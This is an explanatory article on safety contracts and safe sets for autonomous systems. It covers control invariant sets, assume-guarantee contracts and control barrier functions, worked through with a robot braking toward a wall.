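# Safety contracts for autonomous systems: specifying and verifying a set of safe states

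## What a safety contract and a safe set are

A safety contract guarantees that an autonomous system will never do certain things, provided that stated assumptions about its machinery, sensors and surroundings hold. For example, a contract might guarantee that a warehouse vehicle never hits a shelf, on the assumption that the shelves stand still, the brakes reach their rated strength and the distance sensor is accurate to a centimetre. For robots, the guarantee is usually that the machine stays inside a safe set, which is a collection of states from which it can keep avoiding harm indefinitely.

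The ideas come from computer science and from control theory, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. In *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. The mathematics of sets that a system never leaves is older. Nagumo gave exact conditions for a set to have this property in the 1940s, and viability theory later extended them to systems with a controller.

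### States, inputs and sets

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as position, heading and speed. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. The control input is what the controller chooses, such as acceleration and steering rate, within the limits of the motors and brakes. A disturbance is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or the movements of another vehicle. Engineers write the dynamics as ẋ = f(x, u, w), which means that the state's rate of change, ẋ, depends on the current state x, the control input u and the disturbance w.

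The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The state consists of eight numbers, the two-dimensional positions and velocities of both aircraft, and the constraint set contains every state that meets the 30-metre rule. In some of these states a violation is already unavoidable, such as when the following aircraft is 31 metres away and closing too fast to turn aside.

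An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Whether a set is invariant depends on the controller, since one controller may drive the system out of a set in which another would keep it. A control invariant set is therefore more useful to a designer. From every state in it, some permitted control input can keep the system in the set. If there are disturbances, the controller must be able to keep the system in the set despite any of them. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) treats this as a game between two players, in which the disturbance can react to the controller's choice but cannot anticipate it. A set that is control invariant under these rules is also control invariant when the disturbance depends on less information.

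An invariant set is safe when it lies inside the constraint set, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). Invariance alone is not enough, because a wrecked robot that can no longer move also stays in an invariant set. The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set is the maximal safe set, or viability kernel. Outside it, no controller can rule out a violation.

### The robot and the wall

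A robot drives straight toward a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v toward it. The controller can slow the robot at any rate up to a maximum b. The only safety rule is not to hit the wall, so the constraint set is the set of states where d is at least 0.

That set is not a safe set. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that if the robot is exactly at the limit and still moving, no finite braking force can stop it from crossing. The robot can also be too close to stop before it reaches the limit. For example, suppose it is 0.5 m from the wall, with v = 2 m/s and b = 2 m/s². Braking over a distance d lowers v² by 2bd, which here is 2, so v² falls from 4 to 2 and the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken a rule but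 certainly will.

At full braking, the robot takes v/b seconds to stop from speed v. Its speed falls evenly to zero, so it averages v/2 and the robot covers (v/2) × (v/b) = v²/(2b). With b = 2 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s stops in one second and one metre. At 4 m/s it would need four metres.

The set "d at least v²/(2b)" is a safe set. To prove this, call s = d − v²/(2b) the robot's spare distance. Under full braking, d shrinks at the rate v and the braking distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate 2vb/(2b) = v, so s stays constant. A robot that starts with s at least 0 therefore still has s at least 0 when it comes to rest, short of the wall or just touching it, and it can remain there. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, every state in the set also satisfies d at least 0. Control theorists call a function used like s a barrier function. For a robot that is standing still or approaching the wall,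 the set is as large as possible because no permitted input brakes harder. Derajić adds the states in which the robot is moving away from the wall, for which d at least 0 is enough.

Real controllers do not react at once. If 0.1 s can pass before the brakes come on, a robot at a constant 2 m/s travels another 0.2 m and needs 1.2 m in all. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, allow for a robot that accelerates during the delay. With maximum acceleration A and a delay of up to ε, their condition for letting the robot accelerate is

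d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With A = 0 the extra term is εv, the 0.2 m above. With A = 1 m/s² it grows to about 0.31 m, because the robot covers more ground during the delay and then has to brake from a higher speed. The controller uses the longer distance only to decide whether the robot may carry on until the controller next runs. The condition that holds at every instant, and on which their proof relies, still uses the plain stopping distance.

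The robot's contract has the assumption that the wall stands still, the brakes deliver at least b, the controller runs at least every 0.1 s, and the robot starts inside the safe set. Its guarantee is that d never falls below 0. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption as what a component may rely on from its environment and the guarantee as what it must provide in return. Engineers can combine contracts for separate components using an algebra of such pairs.

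How strong the guarantee can be depends on the assumption. If the obstacle is a person instead of a wall, nobody can guarantee that there will be no contact, because the person may walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, called passive safety, which means that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. They assume only that the obstacle stays below a known speed. If a person walks at up to 1 m/s, the robot in the example needs 2.3 m instead of 1.2 m, because the person may walk toward it during the 0.1 s of delay and the 1 s of braking.

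### Two uses of the name

Authors use "safe set" for both the constraint set and its invariant part. In the wall example, the first requires no distance from the wall and the second requires a metre. Hobbs and colleagues, and Derajić, use the term only for the invariant part. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) works through almost the same wall problem and applies the term to every position on the right side of the wall, at any speed. Takayama and colleagues use it for a region defined by linear limits on the state. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safe states as all states that are not failures, and adds that some safe states inevitably lead to failure.

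The looser usage can mislead a designer. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) reports simulations of an object approaching a wall under a controller that sets its acceleration. Runs that began 2 m and 5 m from the wall ended in collision. The controller's guarantee covered only a smaller set that also limited the speed. An object that approaches too fast is outside that set, so the controller is not guaranteed to prevent a collision, even if the object's starting position counts as "safe" under the constraint function.

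From here on, "safe set" means a control invariant set inside the constraint set. The constraint set also contains states that satisfy the constraints now but from which no choice of control inputs can prevent a later violation.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a robot hitting a wall, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its charger. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction exact by treating a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. With a liveness property, any finite beginning of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it, so a robot that has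 stood still for a year may still reach its charger.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in this sense, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the robot reaches its charger within 60 seconds" is a safety property by their definition, because if the robot has not arrived after 60 seconds, an observer with a watch can tell that the requirement has failed for good.

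Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. A safety proof relies on a condition that stays true, such as the spare distance being nonnegative. A liveness proof needs a measure of the remaining work that cannot decrease forever, such as the number of control steps to the goal. In control theory, safety usually corresponds to invariance and liveness to convergence to a target. Takayama and colleagues require only arrival within a specified tolerance, because constant disturbances generally rule out exact convergence.

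Meeting a contract that contains only a safety guarantee doesn't show that a robot is useful, because a robot that never moves also meets it. Mitsch and colleagues mention this controller, along with its opposite, which drives at full speed toward the goal and ignores every obstacle. They also prove liveness for their own robots, and these proofs need stronger assumptions about the surroundings. For passive safety, they need only assume that obstacles have a top speed. To prove that a robot can get across an intersection, they must also assume that the other vehicle keeps above some minimum speed, since otherwise it could stop in the middle and block the way permanently.

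### From the model to the real robot

The argument about spare distance concerned a robot made of two numbers and a rule. A real robot has tyres, a battery and a floor under it. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, who surveyed the assumptions behind published guarantees, write down the step from one to the other:

(the model has property Ĝ) and (assumption A holds) ⇒ (the real system has property G).

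Ĝ is a property of the model and of anything prepared in advance, such as training data or calibration logs. We can establish it by proof or computation, without reference to any physical machine. G is a property of a particular machine in a particular environment, and observation could refute it. The assumption A relates the model and prepared data to the machine and its environment. Every guarantee discussed below has this form, whatever method produced it.

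For the wall robot, Ĝ is the theorem that d stays at least 0. The assumption A includes the claims that the real brakes deliver 2 m/s² and that the delay is never longer than 0.1 s. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s². A robot relying on the 1.2 m rule travels 0.2 m before it brakes, has 1 m left, and hits the wall at 1 m/s. This does not disprove the theorem, which assumes A. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that a guarantee can be lost even if the proof is correct, because the system may have left the conditions under which the proof applied. A false assumption does not make a crash certain, either. With 3 m to spare, the same robot would have stopped on the wet floor, but without a guarantee.

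Engineers can make the assumption easier to satisfy by proving the property for a model that allows a range of behaviours instead of a single one. Mitsch and colleagues let the braking force drop at any time to a known fraction of what was commanded, and lengthen the stopping distance to match. A robot that may lose a quarter of its braking then needs 1.33 m to stop instead of 1 m. The contract now covers the wet floor again, but the robot must also keep further from the wall when the floor is dry.

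Assumptions can also fail by contradicting one another. A contract that assumed both full braking force and a frictionless floor would be formally valid but useless, since no robot could meet both assumptions. Li and colleagues therefore require that an assumption could be true and could be found false. Some assumptions can be much easier to check than others. A monitor can measure delays and sensor errors while the robot runs, but *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* notes that assumptions about human motives or future institutions may be hard to verify directly.

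Several kinds of work can support a guarantee. Mitsch and colleagues observe that testing and simulation can reveal faults but not rule them out, while a proof can rule out faults in a model but not show that the model is realistic. The table extends this comparison.

| Kind of support | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every run of the model has the property | That the real system fits the model |
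| Solver computation | A particular set is safe for a particular model | The fit of the model, and the accuracy of the solver where nobody has checked its result |
| Run-time checking | Each action passed a safety test before the system carried it out | That the test is right, the measurements are true and the fallback works |
| Sampling | A limit on how often failures occur, at a stated confidence | Which runs will fail, and what happens when conditions change |
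| Controlled experiment | What the system did under the conditions of the test | Its behaviour under other conditions |
| Service record | How often failures occurred in actual use | The effect of new software, new places or new users |
| Literature survey | Which assumptions and guarantees researchers report | Whether they hold for any given machine |

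## How assumptions and guarantees are written as contracts

A software contract consists of a precondition and a postcondition. For example, a square-root routine may require a non-negative input and guarantee an output whose square equals the input up to rounding. The caller is responsible for meeting the precondition, and the routine's author is responsible for meeting the postcondition. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to Bertrand Meyer's 1992 work on software design.

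Unlike a square-root routine, which runs once and returns an answer, a robot's controller keeps running, and what it does now depends on what has happened so far. Contracts for physical systems therefore concern signals, which are records of a quantity over time. Sharf and colleagues define a contract as a pair (D, Ω), where the assumption D is a set of input signals and the guarantee Ω is a set of acceptable pairs of input and output signals. A system satisfies the contract if, for every input in D, every output the system could produce forms an acceptable pair with that input.

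One example contract assumes that the input holds a constant value between −1 and 1, and guarantees that after k steps the output is within 2⁻ᵏ of that value. A system that copies its input satisfies this contract, and so does one whose output starts at 0 and halves the gap between its output and the input at each step. Because the contract doesn't refer to the system's state, an engineer can work with it before choosing between the two designs.

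### Splitting the wall robot into two components

The robot in the wall example needed 1.2 m to stop from 2 m/s, including 0.1 s of delay. That calculation treated the distance d to the wall as known, but a real controller has only a measured distance m from a perception component. The perception contract assumes that the wall is in range and the light is adequate, and guarantees that m is within 0.1 m of d. The controller's contract assumes this accuracy, along with the earlier conditions on the wall, the brakes and the delay, and guarantees that d never falls below 0.

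To keep its guarantee at 2 m/s, the controller lets the robot continue only if m is at least 1.3 m, since the true distance is then at least 1.2 m. But when m is 1.3 m, the wall may actually be 1.4 m away, so the robot may brake 0.2 m earlier than it has to.

Components in robot software usually run at different rates and exchange messages, so a contract has to cover the age of a message as well as its accuracy. If a reading is 0.1 s old when the controller uses it, the robot may have moved 0.2 m closer to the wall. The reading can then exceed the true distance by 0.3 m, even though the sensor was accurate to 0.1 m.

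### Refinement, composition and quotient

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In the notation of Sharf and colleagues, (D₁, Ω₁) refines (D₂, Ω₂) if D₁ contains D₂ and every pair in Ω₁ whose input is in D₂ is also in Ω₂. Any system that satisfies the first contract then satisfies the second. If a new sensor has an error of at most 0.05 m in the same light, its contract refines the perception contract, so engineers can install it without proving anything new about the controller. The robot will still keep 1.3 m, although 1.25 m would now be enough. If the sensor achieves 0.05 m only in daylight, its contract doesn't refine the perception contract, because it assumes more.

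Composition combines the contracts of connected components into one. When the first component's output is the second's input, Sharf and colleagues define the combined assumption as the set of inputs that the first component accepts and for which its guarantee ensures an output that the second accepts. For the wall robot, the combined contract does not include the measured distance m. It contains an assumption about the light, the wall, the brakes and the delay, and a guarantee about d.

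Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give general formulas for such operations. The composition of (A, G) and (A′, G′) has the guarantee

(G or not A) and (G′ or not A′),

and the assumption

(A and A′) or (A and not G) or (A′ and not G′).

The last two terms of the assumption admit cases in which a component breaks its own contract. Including them makes the combined assumption as weak as possible, and it is harmless because components that satisfy their contracts never produce these cases.

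| Operation | What it gives | For the wall robot |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | A test of whether one contract can replace another | The 0.05 m sensor contract can replace the 0.1 m one if it assumes no more |
| Composition | A contract for connected components | The robot does not hit the wall, given adequate light, working brakes and so on |
| Quotient | The least demanding contract for a missing component | Given the controller, a requirement on the sensor |
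| Merging | One contract from several requirements on the same component | The sensor must meet both an accuracy limit and a power limit |

The quotient can show that a requirement is stricter than necessary. For the wall robot, safety only requires that m never exceed d by more than 0.1 m. A reading that is too short makes the robot stop early, which is a nuisance but does not cause a collision.

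### Components that depend on each other

Suppose the camera's images blur at speed, so the perception component's readings are accurate only while the robot stays below 3 m/s, and the controller can keep the robot below that speed only while the readings are accurate. Each component's guarantee is then the other's assumption, so it would be circular to conclude from this that both guarantees hold.

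*Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) shows when such reasoning is valid and distinguishes two ways of satisfying a contract. Weak satisfaction means that if the inputs have met the assumption from the start up to time t, then the state and the output have met the guarantee up to time t. Strong satisfaction also requires the output to keep meeting its guarantee until some time t + δ, with δ > 0, and to meet it at the start, before the component can rely on inputs from other components.

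Weak satisfaction is enough when the connections contain no loop and each component's guarantee implies the assumptions of the components it feeds. If a component breaks its guarantee, its input must have violated its assumption, so a component upstream must also have broken its guarantee. Repeating this step leads to a component with nothing upstream. That component cannot have broken its guarantee, because no other component could have violated its assumption, so the original failure is impossible.

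With a loop, the trace can go round forever. Saoud and colleagues give an example with a single component. Its state x starts at 0 and grows at the rate √w, where w is the input, and its output is x. The contract assumes that w is always 0 and guarantees that x is always 0. The component satisfies this contract on its own. When its output is fed back as its input, the equation becomes ẋ = √x, which has the solution x = 0 but also x = t²/4. In the second solution, the assumption and the guarantee fail together immediately after time 0. The guarantee is false, but the component has not breached its contract, because the guarantee never fails while the assumption has held so far.

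A delay removes the problem. Suppose the output is 0 for the first T seconds and then repeats the value x had T seconds earlier. The input is then 0 until T, so x is 0 until T, so the output is 0 until 2T, and so on. Sampling also removes the problem. In the camera example, suppose the controller picks a command every 0.1 s that keeps the speed below 3 m/s until the next control step. Accurate readings up to now then ensure an acceptable speed for slightly longer than now, as strong satisfaction requires.

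Saoud and colleagues prove that one strongly satisfying component in each loop is enough, if the others satisfy their contracts weakly. The theorem also requires that any output guarantee that has held at every moment before t still holds at t. For a continuous output, "at most 3 m/s" meets this condition but "less than 3 m/s" does not, because the speed can stay below 3 m/s until t and equal it at t. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) uses a similar argument for discrete-time networks. Each subsystem stays in its set for one step longer than its neighbours have stayed in theirs, so by induction the guarantee holds across the network.

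A margin can also turn weak satisfaction into strong satisfaction. If a component still meets its guarantee when its inputs go slightly beyond the assumption, and the inputs are continuous, then the guarantee holds for some time after the inputs leave the assumption, because they take time to cross the margin. The component must still start within its guarantee. Saoud and colleagues use margins to recover the small-gain theorem, a standard result about feedback. Suppose the size of a component's output never exceeds γ times the largest input so far plus a constant β, with γ below 1. If the output is fed back as the input, its size never exceeds β/(1 − γ), provided it starts within that bound. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the bound is 2.

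### From contracts to invariant sets

For many robots, the guarantee is that the state stays in a set. Saoud and colleagues show that weak satisfaction is often sufficient for guarantees of this kind, even with loops. Their result covers systems described by differential inclusions, which give a set of possible rates of change at each state instead of a single rate. The rates must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how sharply they can change between states. The √x example violates this condition because the slope of √x is infinite at 0.

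For these systems, a component weakly satisfies its contract exactly when there is an invariant set that contains all the starting states, lies inside the guarantee, and cannot be left while the inputs meet the assumption. If every component has such a set, each one stays in its set when they are combined. As long as all the components are in their sets, all the inputs meet their assumptions, so no component is moving out of its set. The Lipschitz condition then excludes solutions like t²/4, which leave a set even though the equations also allow the system to stay in it.

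In their example of a loop, each of two components moves toward the other's current value. Each assumes that the other stays between 0 and b, and guarantees to do the same. The argument is circular, but the conclusion is correct because neither component can cross 0 or b while the other is in range.

*Invariant Sets for Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Girard, Iovine and Benberkane, 2022) considers contracts for discrete-time systems with a time horizon over which the assumption is evaluated. It proves that a system satisfies such a contract exactly when an auxiliary system has a suitable invariant set. The wall robot illustrates why checking a contract can reduce to finding an invariant set. We can add to the robot's state a flag that stays on while every reading so far has been accurate to 0.1 m and turns off permanently after the first bad one. The contract forbids states in which the flag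 is on and d is below 0. If the robot satisfies the contract, the set of all states it can reach is an invariant set without forbidden states. Conversely, if some invariant set contains the starting states and no forbidden ones, the robot can never reach a forbidden state. Engineers can therefore check contracts with existing methods for computing invariant sets.

### Checking a contract for two vehicles

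Sharf and colleagues check contracts with linear programming, which finds the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Their method needs a linear system and a contract made of linear inequalities. It uses induction, assuming that the guarantee has held up to step n and searching for the inputs and states that would violate it most at step n + 1. If the largest violation is zero or negative, the guarantee also holds at that step.

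Doing this exactly would take infinitely many programs, one for each n. Sharf and colleagues look at only the last few steps and let the state at the start of that window take any value. Any system that passes this test satisfies the contract, but a system that satisfies the contract may still fail, because the solver also considers states the system could never reach. A more exact test would limit the window's first state to the smallest suitable invariant set, but finitely many linear inequalities may not be enough to describe that set.

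Their example has two vehicles in a single lane. The follower must keep at least the distance it covers in two seconds at its current speed, which also prevents it from hitting the leader unless the follower is reversing. The contract assumes that the leader's acceleration and braking never exceed 9.8 m/s². The follower's controller sets its acceleration every 0.1 s from both vehicles' positions and speeds. Two linear programs are enough to check the contract. The first covers the starting state and gives a largest violation of 0. The second covers all later steps and gives −0.2, so the follower always has at least 0.2 m to spare after a step.

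Substituting the control law into the equations of motion confirms the second result. The positions and speeds cancel, and the spare distance after each step is exactly 2 s × 0.1 s × 1 m/s² = 0.2 m. A weakness of the example is that it does not limit the follower's acceleration. If the follower starts at the leader's speed with 10 m to spare, the control law requires an acceleration of 49 m/s² for one step to use up nearly all of that distance, which no ordinary car can achieve. A car that accelerated less would keep a larger gap at that step, but the proof does not cover it because it would be following a different control law.

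Sharf and colleagues use two more linear programs to check whether one contract refines another. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) addresses the harder problem of whether the contracts of several components together refine the contract of the whole system.

### Negotiating contracts

Writing contracts means deciding how much each component should require of its neighbours. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) automates this choice. For each subsystem, the scheme uses sum-of-squares optimisation to compute a barrier function, and from it the widest range of neighbouring behaviour that the subsystem can tolerate. If the neighbours' guarantees don't fit in this range, the scheme tightens them and repeats the calculation.

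One example is a ring of identical rooms, each exchanging heat with the rooms on either side. Every room starts between 24 and 26 degrees and must stay between 20 and 30. In the first round, a room can stay within its limits if its neighbours stay between about 22.9 and 27.1 degrees. The neighbours guarantee only 20 to 30, which is too wide to meet this assumption, so the algorithm requires every room to stay within the narrower range. In the second round, each room assumes its neighbours stay between about 23.3 and 26.7 degrees and can guarantee about 23.8 to 26.2. That guarantee meets the assumption, so the whole ring is safe. Because the rooms are identical, the amount of computation does not depend on how many there are.

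In a platoon of four vehicles, the negotiation starts with the last vehicle and moves forward. The last vehicle can tolerate a speed difference of up to about 0.86 between the leader and the vehicle directly ahead of it, while the original limits allowed about 1.56. The vehicle ahead must meet this tighter limit, and it passes its own requirement to the next vehicle. At the front of the platoon, the permitted difference is only about 0.14. The leader meets this requirement trivially because its speed relative to itself is 0.

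If the algorithm finds no compatible contracts, the system may still be safe. Tan and colleagues restrict the shapes of the sets and the degree of the polynomials, and compatible contracts may exist outside these restrictions. They suggest grouping some subsystems into one and trying again. They prove that their method finds compatible contracts whenever the restrictions allow any, but only for connections without loops and for identical subsystems with a common contract. Under their contracts, each controller knows through communication what its neighbours are doing, which makes it easier to stay safe than if the neighbours' behaviour were unknown.

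### Layered contracts

Many robots have a planner above a faster controller, unlike the side-by-side components described so far. The planner works in discrete steps with a simplified model and sends reference values, such as a target speed, to the controller. Takayama and colleagues write one contract for each layer. The lower layer guarantees that the system meets its constraints at all times, whatever the planner commands, assuming only that disturbances stay within a known bound and that the system starts in a suitable state.

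The lower layer achieves this with a reference governor, a component that gradually passes on the planner's reference. The governor compares the current tracking error with the largest error at which the constraints are still certain to hold. As the error approaches this limit, the governor slows the reference down, and at the limit freezes it until the error has shrunk. Takayama and colleagues avoid the alternative of correcting the controller's motor commands directly because it would change how the lower layer responds to references, and the planner's model depends on that response.

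The system needs both layers to reach a goal. The planner guarantees that its reference never jumps by more than a set amount, and the lower layer then guarantees that it will track the reference to within a tolerance by the next planning step. This tolerance limits the planner's prediction error, and the planner's guarantee of convergence to the goal assumes that limit. The layers depend on each other, but each reference depends only on a measurement from the beginning of the step, so the proof can proceed one step at a time. If the planner finds no valid plan, it repeats its last reference. The system remains safe but may stop making progress.

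Takayama and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of a battery and a supercapacitor on a shared electrical supply. The voltage had to stay between 380 and 420 V, and it stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 V. The battery reached its target charge after about 3.8 s. The lower layer guarantees the voltage and current limits but not the charge limits. Only the planner handles the charge limits, as soft constraints, and it predicted the supercapacitor's charge much less accurately than the battery's. An unreliable planner therefore need not endanger the constraints in the lower layer's contract, but any constraint outside that contract still depends on the planner.

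### Temporal logic and contract tools

Inequalities are convenient for distances and speeds, but a requirement such as "stop after an urgent warning, and move again whenever the road is clear" concerns the order of events. Linear temporal logic expresses such requirements with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". One restricted form, GR(1), has the structure of a contract, because it states that if the environment meets its requirements, then the system meets its own. Each set of requirements consists of initial conditions, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold infinitely often.

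Narter and colleagues write GR(1) contracts for an automatic emergency-braking system with three components. A supervisor chooses between moving, decelerating and stopping, and commands a speed. The vehicle guarantees that its speed at the next step is within 0.5 m/s of the commanded speed. A third component predicts what the distance to the obstacle will be in one second.

An assumption can easily be too weak, as the example shows. The supervisor guarantees that the car moves infinitely often, which is impossible if a hazard is always present. An earlier version of the case study assumed that the urgent and warning signals are each off infinitely often. That assumption holds even if the two signals alternate forever, in which case the car would never be free to move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both signals are off *at the same time* infinitely often.

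They also use the quotient to work out what the supervisor must do. The target contract limits the car's next speed, in metres per second, to the obstacle's distance in metres minus 1. Since the vehicle may exceed its command by 0.5 m/s, the supervisor meets this limit if it commands at most the distance minus 1.5. When the obstacle is 5 m away, it can command up to 3.5 m/s.

Pacti, an open-source program, computes the composition and quotient of contracts. It previously handled contracts in propositional logic and linear arithmetic, and Narter and colleagues have added GR(1). The difficult step is removing internal variables, as was done with m in the wall robot's contract. The exact result may not be expressible in GR(1), in which case their procedures return a correct contract that may assume more about the environment, or guarantee less, than the exact one.

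Other tools mostly check contracts that an engineer has already written. OCRA tests whether the contracts of the parts refine the contract of the whole, AGREE verifies models of a system's architecture against component contracts, and CHASE looks for inconsistent requirements. All of them depend on the underlying theory being right. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, by Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, addresses this with a machine-checked theory of contracts.

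### When an assumption fails

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is false, as with the robot on the wet floor. A component satisfies a contract if "A implies G" is true of it, and an implication with a false premise is always true. Suppose the wall robot reads 1.3 m when the true distance is 1.0 m. It carries on, travels 0.2 m during the delay, brakes over the remaining 0.8 m, and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The controller has still satisfied its contract, and the perception component may have too, if the light was poor. One failed assumption can void a series of guarantees, because each component relies on the one before it.

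Under the definition of Saoud and colleagues, the guarantee holds until the assumption first fails. This is better than losing the guarantee for the whole run, and it identifies when the contract was broken. But because the condition at each time covers the entire history, a single reading spoiled by glare removes the guarantee for the rest of the run, even if every later reading is accurate.

Reactive contracts are one way to handle failures. *Contracts of Reactivity*, by Phan-Minh and Murray, develops a theory of contracts based on reactions to failures, gives an automated procedure for synthesising both contracts and implementations, and simulates an example in GR(1). The wall robot could similarly have a second contract with weaker assumptions. If the sensor's error may have grown to 0.5 m, a reading of 1.3 m guarantees only 0.8 m of true distance, so the robot can be sure of stopping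 in time only from speeds up to 1.6 m/s. If there is no usable reading, the robot brakes to a standstill.

Such a reaction works only if the robot detects the failure early enough. The last good reading was 1.3 m, and the robot needs 1.2 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it can still brake safely if the controller detects the fault by its next step. If the sensor reports distances that are 0.3 m too long without signaling a fault, the controller will not switch contracts unless a second sensor or some other check reveals the error.

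## Mathematical proofs that a system stays in its safe set

A safety proof has to cover every path a system could take, and most systems have no formula for their paths. Engineers avoid this problem by examining the boundary of the safe set. A system can leave the set only by crossing the boundary, so it stays inside if it meets Nagumo's condition, which is that its motion never points outward at the boundary.

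To apply Nagumo's condition, an engineer describes the safe set with a function h of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The system's dynamics determine ḣ, the rate at which h changes. The condition is that ḣ is at least 0 wherever h = 0. Ames and colleagues present this as an exact test for invariance, provided h is smooth and its gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary.

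The wall robot example shows why the slope of h matters. Suppose we describe the states with d ≥ 0 by h = d³. When the robot reaches the wall at speed v, ḣ = −3d²v = 0, so the inequality holds even though the robot is about to drive into the wall. If we use h = d instead, the slope is 1 and ḣ = −v, so the inequality fails, as it should.

Nagumo published the condition in German in 1942, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. One of Nagumo's theorems gives an exact condition for at least one solution from each point of a closed set to remain there for some time. Another shows that every solution remains if the dynamics also satisfy a Lipschitz condition near the set. For the set containing only 0, the equation ẋ = √x from the previous section meets the first condition but not the Lipschitz condition,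 and one solution stays at 0 while another leaves. If the motion points strictly inward all along the boundary, Nagumo's result needs no Lipschitz condition.

### Barrier certificates

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes such as a controller switching modes. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If B never increases as the system moves, B stays at or below 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

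For the wall robot under full braking, B = v²/(2b) − d is a certificate. B is the negative of the spare distance from the first section, and full braking keeps that distance constant. A state beyond the wall has negative d and therefore positive B.

This certificate covers a robot that always brakes. To cover one that also drives, let u be its acceleration toward the wall, with −b as full braking, and let h = d − v²/(2b). Since d shrinks at rate v and v grows at rate u,

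ḣ = −v − vu/b = −v(1 + u/b).

Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would force a moving robot to brake fully even 100 m from the wall. Ames and colleagues explain that such conditions are too strong because they also make every smaller set of the form h ≥ c invariant. A robot with 99 m to spare could therefore never let that margin shrink.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. In the definition of Ames and colleagues, every state must have a permitted input for which

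ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set the right-hand side is very negative, so the condition hardly restricts the controller. On the boundary it becomes Nagumo's condition.

The proof of invariance is short when α(h) is a constant α times h. The quantity e^(αt)h changes at the rate e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which is never negative if the condition holds. It therefore never falls below its starting value, so

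h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h starts at or above zero, it stays at or above zero. For other choices of α, the proof instead uses a standard comparison with a one-dimensional equation.

Substituting the wall robot's ḣ into the condition gives −v(1 + u/b) ≥ −αh, or

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table applies this limit to a robot moving at 2 m/s with b = 2 m/s².

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest permitted u, α = 1 per second | Highest permitted u, α = 2 per second |
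|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

The robot must brake fully at h = 0, whatever the value of α. A larger α only lets it start braking later. Full braking makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the condition throughout the set, so h is a valid control barrier function for brakes of strength b.

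The theorem of Ames and colleagues also requires the controller to be Lipschitz continuous. When the robot is at rest against the wall, ḣ is 0 for every u, so the inequality alone permits it to accelerate into the wall. But at nearby boundary states, where the robot is moving forward slowly, u must be −b or lower. A continuous controller cannot jump from such a value to a positive one, so it must also brake at the wall.

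A converse also holds for closed and bounded sets. If some controller can keep the system in such a set, then h satisfies the condition on the set for some α, so requiring the condition doesn't rule out any such set.

The theorem also implies that a system pushed out of the set by noise or model error returns to it, because the condition requires h to rise when h is negative. This requires an input that can make h rise. The wall robot has no such input while it moves forward, because even full braking only holds h constant, so it will hit the wall if a disturbance pushes it outside the set.

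A safety filter, the subject of a later section, applies the condition by changing the main controller's command as little as possible.

### Bounded disturbances

Suppose that a disturbance adds a vector w to the state's rate of change, and that its size never exceeds w̄. It can lower ḣ by at most w̄ times the steepness of h, written |∇h|. A robust condition therefore requires the undisturbed rate to satisfy

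ḣ ≥ −α(h) + w̄|∇h|.

If a sloping floor can change the robot's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² either way, the limit becomes u ≤ b(αh/v − 1) − 0.5. At h = 0 the robot would have to brake at 2.5 m/s², but its brakes only reach 2 m/s². The old h is no longer a valid barrier, and changing α cannot fix it because α has no effect at h = 0.

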